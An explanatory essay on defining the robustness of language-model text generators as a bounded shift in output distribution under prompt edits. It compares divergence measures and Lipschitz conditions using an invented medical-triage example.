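# Defining the robustness of text generators by how far their output distribution may shift

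## Why define a text generator's robustness by its output distribution?

A text generator draws its output at random from a probability distribution that depends on the input. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the main example. A user types a prompt and gets one of the very many replies the model could have produced. In machine learning, a system is robust if its behaviour stays much the same when its input changes in a way that ought not to matter, such as a typing error or a rewording. Researchers first defined this precisely for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels, but their definition does not apply directly to generators. One way to adapt it is to require that a slight change to the prompt shift the distribution of replies by at most a stated amount.

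### From a prompt to a distribution over replies

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text, often whole words and often pieces of words. For a given prompt the model computes a score (the logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), with z_i the logit of token i and T a setting known as the temperature,

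p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, computes fresh probabilities for the next position and draws again. It stops when it draws a special end symbol or, as *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) notes of practical use, when the text hits a maximum length. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a reply y with tokens y_1 to y_n, on prompt x,

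P_x(y) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_n | x, y_1 … y_(n−1)) · p(end | x, y).

P_x is the probability distribution over every reply the model could give to prompt x. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a probability distribution over strings. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes it as a map from each input to a distribution over outputs. A reply is then one draw from P_x. Nobody can write P_x out in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. But each text has a definite probability, so a requirement on P_x makes sense even where a tester can only estimate whether it holds.

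The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks the model for a single letter: A for "see a doctor today", B for "see a doctor this week", or C for "stay at home". On the original prompt, the model answers A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. When the user misspells a word in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Those figures hold at temperature 1. A temperature below 1 tilts the draw towards the tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 tilts it towards the unlikely ones, as *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) explains. At temperature 0 the system simply takes the likeliest token every time (greedy decoding). Putting the example through the softmax formula gives this:

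| Temperature | Original prompt: A, B, C | After the typo: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |

The model and the typo are the same in every row, yet the drop in the probability of A rises from zero at temperature 0 to almost 0.13 at temperature 0.5, then falls to 0.05 at temperature 2. Temperature 0 can also magnify a shift. If two answers had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a typo swapped them, the output distribution would barely change at temperature 1, but the reply would flip completely at temperature 0. P_x therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a bound on how far it moves holds only for those settings. Users cannot always choose these settings. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated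 Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 does not let the user set the temperature.

### Where the classifier definition breaks down

The usual definition of robustness for a classifier is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if every input within a small radius of x gets the same top label as x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this definition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits such a property into a condition on the input (here, that the changed input is close to the original) and a condition on the output (that the label is unchanged). Verifying the property means showing that the output condition holds whenever the input condition does.

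This works because a classifier returns one output per input, but a sampler can fail the test even when the prompt is unchanged. In the example, two independent runs on the original prompt agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so they give different letters 46% of the time. One run on the original prompt and one on the misspelt prompt give different letters 51% of the time. Comparing single replies therefore barely distinguishes a changed distribution from an unchanged one. Rauba and colleagues object to the common practice of querying a model, editing the prompt, querying again and comparing the two answers, because any difference may be due to chance. They propose asking whether the two output distributions differ.

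Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make a text generator deterministic. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a research post published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens and 8 said New York City. The replies differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects that order. When the company's engineers switched to arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. The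 new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test that the standard software finished in 26.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) had already observed the practical effect in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, using settings meant to make the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently produced the same accuracy on all the tasks, let alone the same wording.

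Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared repeating a prompt exactly with swapping in synonyms or rewording it. At temperature 0, the number of distinct replies as a share of all runs was 0.24 on exact repeats and 0.57 on edited prompts for GPT-4o mini, and 0.09 and 0.27 for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, the two conditions were almost identical, at 0.99 and 1.00 for both models. Nearly every run produced a new text whatever the prompt, so counting changed replies at that temperature doesn't show the effect of the edit. The preprint is weak evidence for exact numbers because it has one author, covers two small models and gives conflicting descriptions of the Llama version, but the saturation at 0.7 is to be expected in any free-text task.

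Even without randomness, a generator would often have many acceptable replies, but the classifier definition allows only one. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which are different strings but give the same advice. A rule that required identical strings would fail a model for switching between them. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey written before chatbots became common, defined robustness as accuracy on changed test data, but acknowledged that this was "less well defined" for text generation because there was no reliable way to score one open-ended text against another. Testers still treat fixed choices and free text separately. *LANTERN* (2026) asks for stable accuracy when the model picks from fixed choices, and for coherence and fidelity to the task when it writes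 freely.

### The template and its free choices

Stating the requirement on distributions deals with the randomness directly. Let x' be a changed version of the prompt, B(x) the set of changes against which someone claims robustness, D a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and r the permitted shift. The generator is robust at x if

D(P_x, P_x') ≤ r for every x' in B(x).

The classifier definition is a special case of this template. A classifier puts probability 1 on a single label, so if r is 0 and D is zero only for identical distributions, the template requires that the label not change. A sampler can't meet r = 0 in practice, because almost any edit slightly changes the numbers inside the network, and so do conditions on the server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs on several kinds of chip. They varied very little near 0 and 1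 but noticeably between 0.2 and 0.8, where most of the probabilities in the triage example lie. If r is smaller than this variation, the test will pick up differences caused by the hardware. To use a smaller r, one can either fix the serving conditions or count the server's varying load as another source of randomness in P_x.

Everything else in the template is open, starting with B(x). *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) lists prompt changes ranging from typing errors and paraphrases to deliberate attacks. A "small" change can be defined by the number of characters or words changed, or by closeness of meaning. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), allows for the Hamming distance (how many positions differ), the Levenshtein distance (how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one text into the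 other) or a semantic distance. Counting edits gives a precisely defined set, but it includes changes that should matter. If the prompt reports a fever of 37 degrees and a one-character edit makes it 39, a good triage system ought to shift towards A, and a bound over all one-character edits would penalise it for doing so. A set of paraphrases avoids this, but then a person or another model has to decide what counts as a paraphrase, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those decisions. With either approach, someone has to judge which differences are irrelevant in order to choose B(x).

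Of these choices, mathematicians have studied D most. Total variation would be 0.1 after the typo, the same as the largest change in the probability of any answer. The KL divergence uses ratios, so it reflects that B became 50% more likely and A about 14% less likely. A Wasserstein distance also depends on where the probability went, and moving it from "today" to "this week" counts as a smaller shift than moving it from "today" to "stay at home".

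The template gives no way to choose r. With total variation, the typo passes at r = 0.15 and fails at r = 0.05, and which result is right depends only on how people use the answers.

### One pair, an average, or the worst case

People use the same words for quite different claims about robustness. A claim about a pair, such as the original prompt and one particular misspelling, is the easiest to test and tells a user the least. The template makes a worst-case claim, that the bound holds for every member of B(x), including the ones nobody thought of. Claims about averages, over edits or over prompts, fall between these two in strength, and an average can hide a large shift. Suppose B(x) holds 100 misspellings, of which 99 leave the triage probabilities unchanged and one lowers the probability of A from 0.7 to 0. The average fall is 0.007. That is a fair description of the risk for a patient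 who makes a random slip, but not for anyone facing an attacker, who will look for the one harmful misspelling and use it every time.

Maloyan's measure mixes the two. For each prompt it takes the largest divergence that any permitted edit causes, divides by the maximum possible, subtracts the result from 1, and then averages over prompts. A score of 0.95 could come from a generator that shifts by a twentieth of the maximum on every prompt. It could equally come from one that is perfectly stable on 19 prompts out of 20 and entirely unstable on the last. (Maloyan compares next-token probabilities along a fixed reference reply rather than distributions over whole replies, and warns that the score changes with the way one picks that reply.)

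Testing can prove a worst-case claim only if every variant in B(x) can be checked, which is rarely possible. A prompt of 200 lower-case letters has 5,000 variants with one letter replaced and more than 12 million with two. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) notes that the usual robustness scores, including the worst result over a set of trials, show sensitivity only to the changes someone tried and guarantee nothing about the rest.

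### What a definition by loss or accuracy would miss

Most work on language-model robustness still starts from task performance. In their survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define robustness as the ability to maintain "performance, consistency, and reliability" across a wide range of prompts. Their formula adds the model's loss (its penalty for departing from a reference answer) on the original data, its loss on the altered data, and a consistency term that measures the distance between the two losses. They choose the model parameters that minimize this total under the worst alteration. They suggest KL divergence for the distance, which is odd because KL compares distributions, while the formula as written compares losses, which are single numbers.

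That is a weaker notion of consistency than the template's. If A is the right answer in the triage example and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to A, the typo raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.51, so the formula detects it. Another edit could leave A at 0.7 but move B to 0 and C to 0.3. The loss would not change and the consistency term would be zero, yet the generator would be three times as likely to send home a patient who needs a doctor. Accuracy under greedy decoding misses both edits, because A remains the most likely answer after each. A bound on the distributions catches both. It also needs no reference answer, which matters because many prompts have none, and Rauba and colleagues deliberately avoid using one.

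The loss-based definition has its own advantages. It allows the right answer to change when the prompt is altered, while the template can handle such prompts only by excluding them from B(x). It also connects robustness to correctness, which the template does not. A triage system that answered C to every patient would satisfy the template with r = 0 for any B(x) and any D. An edit that raised the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.95 would be a larger shift than the typo and would breach a bound of 0.2 in total variation, although the patient would be better off.

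## What does each measure of divergence promise?

The template D(P_x, P_x') ≤ r leaves the measure D open, and the choice of D determines what a user can conclude from a bound. Users mostly care about events, such as a reply that is harmful, gives a wrong dose, or sends a sick patient home. Let S be the set of replies that count as harmful, so that P_x(S) is the probability of a harmful reply to prompt x. Users then need to know how large P_x'(S) can become, given P_x(S) and r. For a rare event, this maximum varies by a factor of thousands from one measure to another, even at the same r.

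### Total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P_x, P_x') = max over S of |P_x(S) − P_x'(S)| = ½ Σ_y |P_x(y) − P_x'(y)|.

The two expressions agree because probabilities add up to one. Whatever probability some replies lose, others gain, so the sum counts it twice. The event with the largest change is the set of all replies that lost probability (or all that gained it). In the triage example, A falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and B rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the total variation is half of 0.1 + 0.1, which is 0.10. Some papers, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), leave out the half, which gives 0.20 for the same typo, so a threshold in "total variation" is ambiguous unless the formula is given.

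If S is the set of harmful replies, the guarantee is additive: P_x'(S) ≤ P_x(S) + r. The same bound holds for every other set of replies, including those nobody had in mind when choosing r.

Total variation can also be interpreted using paired draws. A coupling of P_x and P_x' draws a pair of replies, Y and Y', such that Y on its own follows P_x and Y' on its own follows P_x', though the two may depend on each other in any way. Total variation equals the smallest probability of Y ≠ Y' that any coupling can reach (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*).

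To see that no coupling can go lower, take any event S. Then

P_x(S) − P_x'(S) = Pr(Y in S) − Pr(Y' in S) ≤ Pr(Y in S and Y' not in S) ≤ Pr(Y ≠ Y').

One way to reach the minimum is to draw a single reply from the overlap of the two distributions and use it for both prompts, with probability Σ_y min(P_x(y), P_x'(y)) = 1 − TV. Otherwise, Y is drawn from the part of P_x that exceeds P_x', and Y' from the part of P_x' that exceeds P_x. These parts have no reply in common, so Y and Y' differ exactly in this second case, which has probability TV.

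In the triage example the overlap is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. If we pair the draws so that they match as often as possible, both prompts get the same letter 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the original prompt gets A and the misspelt one gets B. Independent runs gave different letters 51% of the time, but most of that disagreement came from the generator's ordinary randomness. Pairing removes that part and leaves the 10% due to the typo.

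### From a bound on text to a bound on verdicts

Developers rarely look at the probabilities of whole texts. They use a judge (a person or a second model that labels each reply) or a filter that blocks some replies. A bound on the divergence between two prompts' output distributions also holds for the judged or filtered results because, by the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to both distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

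For total variation, this follows from the coupling. Suppose we draw the pair (Y, Y') so that the two replies are as unlikely as possible to differ, then pass both to the judge, using the same random choices for each if the judge makes any. The verdicts can differ only when the replies differ, so the total variation between the verdicts is at most the total variation between the replies.

The KL divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions, needs a different argument. A judge with a fixed rule merges all replies that get the same label, such as "safe", into one outcome. If two replies have probabilities p_1 and p_2 under one distribution and q_1 and q_2 under the other, merging them replaces p_1 ln(p_1/q_1) + p_2 ln(p_2/q_2) with (p_1 + p_2) ln((p_1 + p_2)/(q_1 + q_2)). By the log-sum inequality, the new term is never larger than the old sum, so merging never increases the KL divergence.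 Van Erven and Harremoës state this result for a family of divergences that includes KL, and for random judges as well as fixed ones.

A filter that checks only whether the patient should see a doctor merges A and B. The merged outcome has probability 0.9 on both prompts, so every divergence drops to zero. For a filter that checks only for "today", the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. Total variation stays at 0.10, but the KL divergence falls from 0.027 to 0.022 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

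A single bound on the text therefore covers any judge, even one built later. The reverse doesn't hold, since a generator can pass under one judge and fail badly under another. But many judges read the prompt as well as the reply, so an edit to the prompt reaches them directly. The inequality then no longer applies, because the judge is using a different rule for each reply. Showing the judge the original prompt in both cases restores it.

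### KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

For two distributions P and Q over replies,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

For the typo, KL(P_x ‖ P_x') is about 0.027 nats and KL(P_x' ‖ P_x) is about 0.029. The two directions can differ more than this. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if P gives some probability to a reply to which Q gives none. This happens at temperature 0 whenever the edit changes the most likely reply. At higher temperatures the softmax keeps every probability above zero, but samplers that discard unlikely tokens set some probabilities back to zero.

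A KL bound makes no direct statement about the probability of an event. The usual translation is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2).

In the triage example it gives 0.116, against a true value of 0.10. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof that starts from data processing. Pick an event S and let a = P(S) and b = Q(S). Merging all replies into "in S" and "not in S" gives

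KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

where the small letters mark the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. This quantity is the integral of (a − u) / (u(1 − u)) as u runs from b to a. Since u(1 − u) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(a − b)². So KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2(a − b)² for every event, and taking the event with the largest gap gives Pinsker's inequality.

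Above 2 nats the inequality is useless. Total variation can't exceed 1 anyway, and at 2 nats the right-hand side reaches 1. This matters for text because the KL divergence accumulates along a reply, so a long answer can pass 2 nats even if the distribution of each token barely moves. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound instead:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P ‖ Q))).

The right-hand side always stays below 1. At 2 nats it is 0.93, and at 5 nats it is 0.997, which guarantees a user little. At small divergences the bound is worse than Pinsker's by a factor of up to √2 (it gives 0.163 for the typo), but it is better above about 1.6 nats.

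Total variation gives no general upper bound on KL divergence. Suppose an edit raises the probability of one reply from one in a trillion to 0.01 and lowers the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. Total variation is 0.01, but KL(P_x' ‖ P_x) is about 0.22 nats. If the reply's starting probability were zero, the KL divergence would be infinite.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities. It compares both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

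JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the typo is about 0.007 nats. As *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes, it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), even when the distributions have no reply in common, and its square root is a true distance. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) bounds the unhalved version above and below by functions of total variation. For the halved version used here, those bounds are TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV · ln 2. A Jensen–Shannon bound of r therefore limits the change in any event's probability to √(2r).

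### Rényi and maximum divergence

The Rényi divergence of order β is

D_β(P ‖ Q) = (1/(β − 1)) ln Σ_y P(y)^β Q(y)^(1−β).

The order β sets how heavily large ratios of P(y) to Q(y) count. As β approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence, and as β grows without limit, it becomes ln max_y P(y)/Q(y), the largest log-ratio for any single reply. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence never falls as the order rises. From the misspelt prompt to the original, it is 0.029 at order 1, 0.062 at order 2, 0.27 at order 10 and 0.41 in the limit. This limit is ln(0.3/0.2), from answer B. In the other direction, the limit is ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15. The maximum divergence is the larger of the two limits, 0.41.

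A bound of r on the maximum divergence means that no reply becomes more than e^r times as likely, or less than e^(−r) times as likely. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its replies, so the same factor holds for events:

e^(−r) P_x(S) ≤ P_x'(S) ≤ e^r P_x(S).

A bound on the maximum divergence limits the factor by which any output's probability can rise, just as differential privacy limits the influence of one person's record. This guarantee is strong but hard to meet, because it covers even the least likely outputs. If an edit raises the probability of some gibberish reply from 10^(−12) to 10^(−9), the maximum divergence is at least 6.9, although users will almost never see that reply and the total variation may be as low as 10^(−9).

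A bound at a finite order β > 1 falls in between. For any event,

P_x'(S) ≤ (e^r P_x(S))^((β−1)/β).

As β approaches 1, the exponent goes to 0 and the right-hand side goes to 1, so this formula gives no useful bound for KL, and one has to use the yes-or-no divergence instead.

### A harmful reply with probability one in a million

Suppose the original prompt produces a particular harmful reply once in a million runs. The table shows the highest probability each bound allows for that reply after the prompt is edited.

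| Bound | Highest probability after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Jensen–Shannon ≤ 0.01 | 0.029 |
| Total variation ≤ 0.01 | 0.010 |
| KL(P_x ‖ P_x') ≤ 0.01 | 0.010 |
| KL(P_x' ‖ P_x) ≤ 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Rényi of order 2, P_x' against P_x, ≤ 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum divergence ≤ 0.5 | 0.00000165 |

A total variation bound of 0.01 allows the probability of a harmful reply to rise from one in a million to 0.010001, or about 10,000 harmful replies per million runs. A change of one percentage point is small for common outcomes but very large for this one.

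The KL figures come from solving kl(a, b) = 0.01 for the unknown probability. This works because, by the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions is at least the KL divergence between the probabilities they assign to any single event. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same step to derive lower bounds on KL. The equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it easily. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends inverting the divergence numerically because the result is always at least as tight as Pinsker's inequality, and much tighter when the probabilities are small. Here Pinsker's inequality would give a limit of 0.07, about 45 times the correct figure.

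The direction of the KL divergence makes a sixfold difference. KL(P_x' ‖ P_x) averages the log-ratio over replies to the edited prompt, so a reply that has become 1,600 times as likely adds a lot to the average. KL(P_x ‖ P_x') averages over replies to the original prompt. The harmful reply is rare there, so its ratio adds little, and the bound is no better than the one from total variation. KL(P_x' ‖ P_x) is therefore the better choice for limiting new bad behaviour after an edit.

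The exact calculation is easier at order 2. Van Erven and Harremoës give D_2 = ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ_y (P(y) − Q(y))²/Q(y). Solving this for the yes-or-no case gives 0.0001, whereas the general formula for events at order β gives only 0.001.

In the table, the maximum divergence has a bound fifty times larger and still limits the harmful reply most tightly. With r = 0.5, the harmful reply can become about 1.65 times as likely (e^0.5). With r = 0.01, the factor would be 1.01. The same r is therefore not equally strict across measures. For a common event, the order can even reverse. From a starting probability of 0.5, a maximum divergence of 0.5 permits a rise to 0.70, because the complement can shrink only by the same factor, while a total variation of 0.01 permits a rise only to 0.51.

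### Wasserstein distance

None of the measures so far depends on what the replies mean or how they are worded. The Wasserstein distance adds a ground distance d(y, y') between single replies and uses the coupling that keeps the average distance as small as possible:

W(P_x, P_x') = min over couplings of the average of d(Y, Y').

If d is 1 for any two different replies and 0 for identical ones, W is total variation. In the triage example, if A and B are at distance 1, the typo moves 0.1 of probability over that distance, so W = 0.10. If somebody judges the two answers to be near-paraphrases and puts them at distance 0.1, W falls to 0.01 even though the generator has not changed.

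Gibbs and Su give an equivalent definition of W as the largest difference in the average of h(y) between the two output distributions, over all functions h that change by no more than d(y, y') between any two replies y and y'. If a severity score for replies meets this condition, a bound of r on W limits the shift in the average score to r.

A small Wasserstein bound can still allow a large rise in the probability of a harmful reply, because a harmless reply and a harmful one can be very close together. Suppose d is the share of words that differ, and a 20-word reply tells the patient to take one tablet. Changing "one" to "ten" gives a dangerous reply at distance 0.05. A Wasserstein bound of 0.01 then allows a probability of up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 to move from the safe reply to the dangerous one, so the probability of the dangerous reply could rise from one in a million to about one in five.

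A Wasserstein bound of r also limits the probability of S, the set of harmful replies. If every harmful reply is at least a distance t from every harmless one, each pair with one of each contributes at least t to the average distance, so P_x'(S) ≤ P_x(S) + r/t. Without such a gap, the bound holds only for a neighbourhood: P_x'(S) ≤ P_x(S^t) + r/t, where S^t contains every reply within t of a harmful one. Gibbs and Su use the same reasoning to relate the Wasserstein distance to the Prokhorov metric, which also compares an event with its neighbourhood. A safety claim needs a ground distance that puts harmful replies far from harmless ones, and a distance that counts words won't do that reliably.

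The data processing inequality also needs a condition for Wasserstein distance, because a judge that gives very different verdicts on similar replies can turn a small distance between distributions of texts into a large one between distributions of verdicts.

### What Pinot and colleagues proved for randomized classifiers

An earlier version of this template comes from research on image classifiers. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that add random noise to an image or to a layer of the network before choosing a label. The noise protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Because the noise also makes the label random, the paper defines robustness in terms of the output distribution. For at least a share 1 − γ of inputs, no change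 of size up to α may shift that distribution by more than r. (The paper writes ε for r.) With γ = 0.05, the classifier may fail completely on up to one input in twenty.

The later paper drops that allowance. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021), a randomized classifier m is robust if, for every input x and every change τ,

size of τ ≤ α implies D(m(x), m(x + τ)) ≤ r.

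Because the bound holds at every input, x and x + τ can swap places, so it holds in both directions even if D is not symmetric. A claim about one prompt and its variants lacks this guarantee and needs a stated direction.

In 2019 Pinot and colleagues gave three criteria for choosing D. Coherence means that the measure suits the task, strength means that a bound on it implies bounds on many others, and tractability means that it can be computed. They considered total variation the most coherent choice for classification, since it replaces a yes-or-no test of whether two labels match with a scale from 0 to 1, but found it hard to compute. The Rényi divergence is strong and has simple formulas for common kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise. A Rényi bound also implies a total variation bound that, like the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, always stays below 1, the maximum total variation. In their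 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues still use both measures and show that the two together cover several others, but they leave open whether either is the most appropriate.

Their main use of the definition is to limit the damage an attacker can do. The risk R of a randomized classifier is the probability of a wrong label, averaged over inputs. The adversarial risk R_adv is the same average after an attacker has picked the worst permitted change to each input. If the classifier is robust with level r in total variation, then

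R_adv ≤ R + r.

The proof takes a line or two, because "the label is wrong" is an event and total variation limits how much its probability can rise on each input. A classifier that errs 5% of the time and has r = 0.02 errs at most 7% of the time under attack. This bound gives part of the link to correctness that the template lacks, but if a classifier is already often wrong, it only keeps an attacker from raising the error rate much further.

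If the Rényi divergence of order β is at most r, then R_adv ≤ (e^r R)^((β−1)/β). With R = 0.05 and r = 0.5, this bound is about 0.08 for the maximum divergence (β → ∞) but 0.29 for order 2, which is a poor guarantee for a classifier that starts out 95% accurate.

How small r can be in practice is a separate question. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Pinot and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy above 0.82 and guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against changes of Euclidean length 0.5. The guarantee therefore allows such changes to cause additional errors on more than a third of all images, though real attacks may do less harm.

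### From a few labels to text

The definition carries over to text generators. Pinot and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that it doesn't depend on the nature of the output space, so whole replies can take the place of labels. The risk result carries over too, because its proof needs only a fixed set of wrong outputs for each input. If the wrong outputs are the harmful replies, a total variation bound of r limits how far an attacker can raise the average rate of harmful replies. However, the set must stay the same when the prompt changes. A slightly altered photograph keeps its true label, but changing a patient's temperature from 37 to 39 degrees in a prompt changes which triage answers are harmful.

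Other results are useful only when there are few labels. For example, the likeliest label can't change if it leads the runner-up by more than 2r. In triage, A leads B by 0.5, so any r below 0.25 keeps A on top. But a reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.00003. Even if it is the likeliest reply, it can't lead by more than that, so the result doesn't apply unless r is below about 0.000015.

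The 2021 paper also has a bound that uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With H(m(x)) for the entropy of the output distribution,

R_adv − R ≤ 1 − e^(−r) · average of e^(−H(m(x))).

Its proof bounds the chance that two independent draws differ. This is the same weak comparison under which two draws from the triage generator differed 46% of the time. The entropy of the triage answers is 0.80 nats, so even at r = 0 the formula permits a gap of 0.55. A 100-token reply with one nat of entropy per token has a total entropy of 100 nats, which makes the permitted gap indistinguishable from 1. Their estimate of how well a robust classifier generalizes from its training data has the same weakness, because it contains the square root of the number of labels, and ten-token texts have about 10^47 labels.

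Bounds on the Wasserstein distance also change when the output is text rather than a label. Pinot and colleagues show that this distance is at most the total variation times the largest distance between any two outputs. That largest distance always exists for ten labels, but may not for texts of unlimited length if the ground distance counts edited words. Suppose an edit to the input gives a probability of 1/10,000 to a reply 10,000 words longer than the usual one. The total variation is 0.0001, but the Wasserstein distance is about one word, and it would grow with the length of the reply even if the probability stayed the same. Setting a maximum reply length or capping the ground distance restores the bound.

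## In what sense is such a bound a Lipschitz condition?

The template permits the same shift r for every change in B(x), whether the change touches one letter or twenty. A Lipschitz condition makes the permitted shift proportional to the size of the change. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, give the general definition. Take a function f between two spaces, each with its own notion of distance. It is K-Lipschitz if the distance between f(x) and f(x') is never more than K times the distance between x and x'. For a text generator, the inputs are prompts with some distance d, the outputs are distributions over replies, and D measures how far apart the distributions are:

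D(P_x, P_x') ≤ L · d(x, x') for all prompts x and x'.

If B(x) is the set of prompts within distance α of x, this distance form implies the template with r = Lα. The template at one prompt does not imply the distance form, because it allows the smallest change in B(x) to cause the whole shift r. This difference matters for photographs, which can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The two forms are much closer for text, where the smallest change is a single edit.

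### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used this condition for decisions about people. One of their examples was an advertising network that sorted web users into 66 groups using data such as browsing history, so that a credit card company could decide which card to show each of them. They describe such a system as a map M from each person to a probability distribution over outcomes, and they call it fair if

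D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y,

where d expresses how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. The constant L is missing only because d already includes it. They consider total variation and the maximum divergence for D. Total variation can't exceed 1, so whoever designs d has to squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. The maximum divergence has no ceiling, and a large d then simply imposes a weak condition, which is why they think it may be the better choice. They also point out that differential privacy is the special case in which x and y are databases and d is proportional to the number of records that differ.

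A map that gives everyone the same distribution always satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function and look for the map that satisfies the condition with the lowest expected loss. A linear program can find this map, but its size grows with the number of people and outcomes, making it too large to use for whole texts.

Dwork and colleagues prove a more useful result here, about groups. The share of people who get a given answer can differ between any two groups by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the average distance between paired prompts under the best possible pairing. Suppose some patients write fluent English and others make more spelling mistakes. If the two groups' prompts can be paired so that the prompts in a pair differ by three edits on average, and L is 0.02 per edit in total variation, then the share of patients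 who get the answer "see a doctor today" can differ between the groups by at most 0.06.

Probability theory has an older version of this condition. A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each input, so a text generator with fixed sampling settings is one. Dobrushin's coefficient, introduced by Roland Dobrushin in the 1950s, is the largest total variation distance between the distributions that a kernel assigns to any two inputs. It equals the smallest possible L when d is 1 for every pair of different inputs. For a chatbot the coefficient is nearly 1, because a question about tax and a question about soup get replies with almost nothing in common. A useful condition therefore needs a d that is smaller for similar prompts than for dissimilar ones.

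### From one edit to several

Let d be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one prompt into the other. If two prompts are k edits apart, a chain of k single edits connects them. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so if no single edit to any prompt shifts the output distribution by more than r, then k edits shift it by at most kr. The template with one-edit changes, required at every prompt, is therefore equivalent to the distance form with L = r.

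With r = 0.02, five edits can shift the distribution by at most 0.10. At fifty edits the limit reaches 1, the largest possible value, and so guarantees nothing. The maximum divergence also adds up along the chain. Dwork and colleagues show that total variation is at most 1 − e^(−D), where D is the maximum divergence, so a maximum divergence of 0.02 per edit still limits the total variation after fifty edits to 0.63.

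The argument works only if the bound holds at every text along the chain, including nonsense. Changing "cough" to "fever" one letter at a time means going through strings such as "fevgh". A tester who has checked single edits only around well-formed prompts can't extend the result to two edits.

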